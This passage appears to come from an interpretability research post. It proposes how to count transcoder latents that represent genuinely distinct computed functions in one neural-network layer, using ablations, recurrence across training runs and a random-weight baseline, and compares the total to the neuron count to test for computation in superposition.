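- Remove the latent's contribution from the original layer's output and check whether behaviour changes on text where the latent is active. Removing an equally large vector in an unrelated direction should have less effect.
- Keep only latents that recur in a second training run, and count a group of latents once if they all describe the same property.
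- Leave out any latent whose value is a weighted sum of the inputs and latents already counted.
- Repeat the whole procedure on a layer with random weights. That count may not be zero, because random layers also make nonlinear functions readable, but the difference would indicate how much training adds.

Testing every latent would take a lot of work, but a random sample could give a first estimate. In a transcoder with 262,144 latents on a layer with 10,240 neurons, more than about 4% of the sample would have to pass for the estimated total to exceed the number of neurons. The share that passes should exceed this threshold by some margin, because the sample wouldn't reveal every duplicate.

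Existing studies cover parts of this count. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* identifies recurring latents in a single layer and shows which of them are copies of neurons. It doesn't test whether each remaining latent is easier to read from the neurons than from the layer's input, and it doesn't remove those latents one at a time. Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time, but those latents were spread over many layers.

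A total well above the number of neurons would be strong evidence of computation in superposition. A low total would be harder to interpret, because the transcoder might have missed most of the functions, as three of the four types of SAE did when the true features were known.
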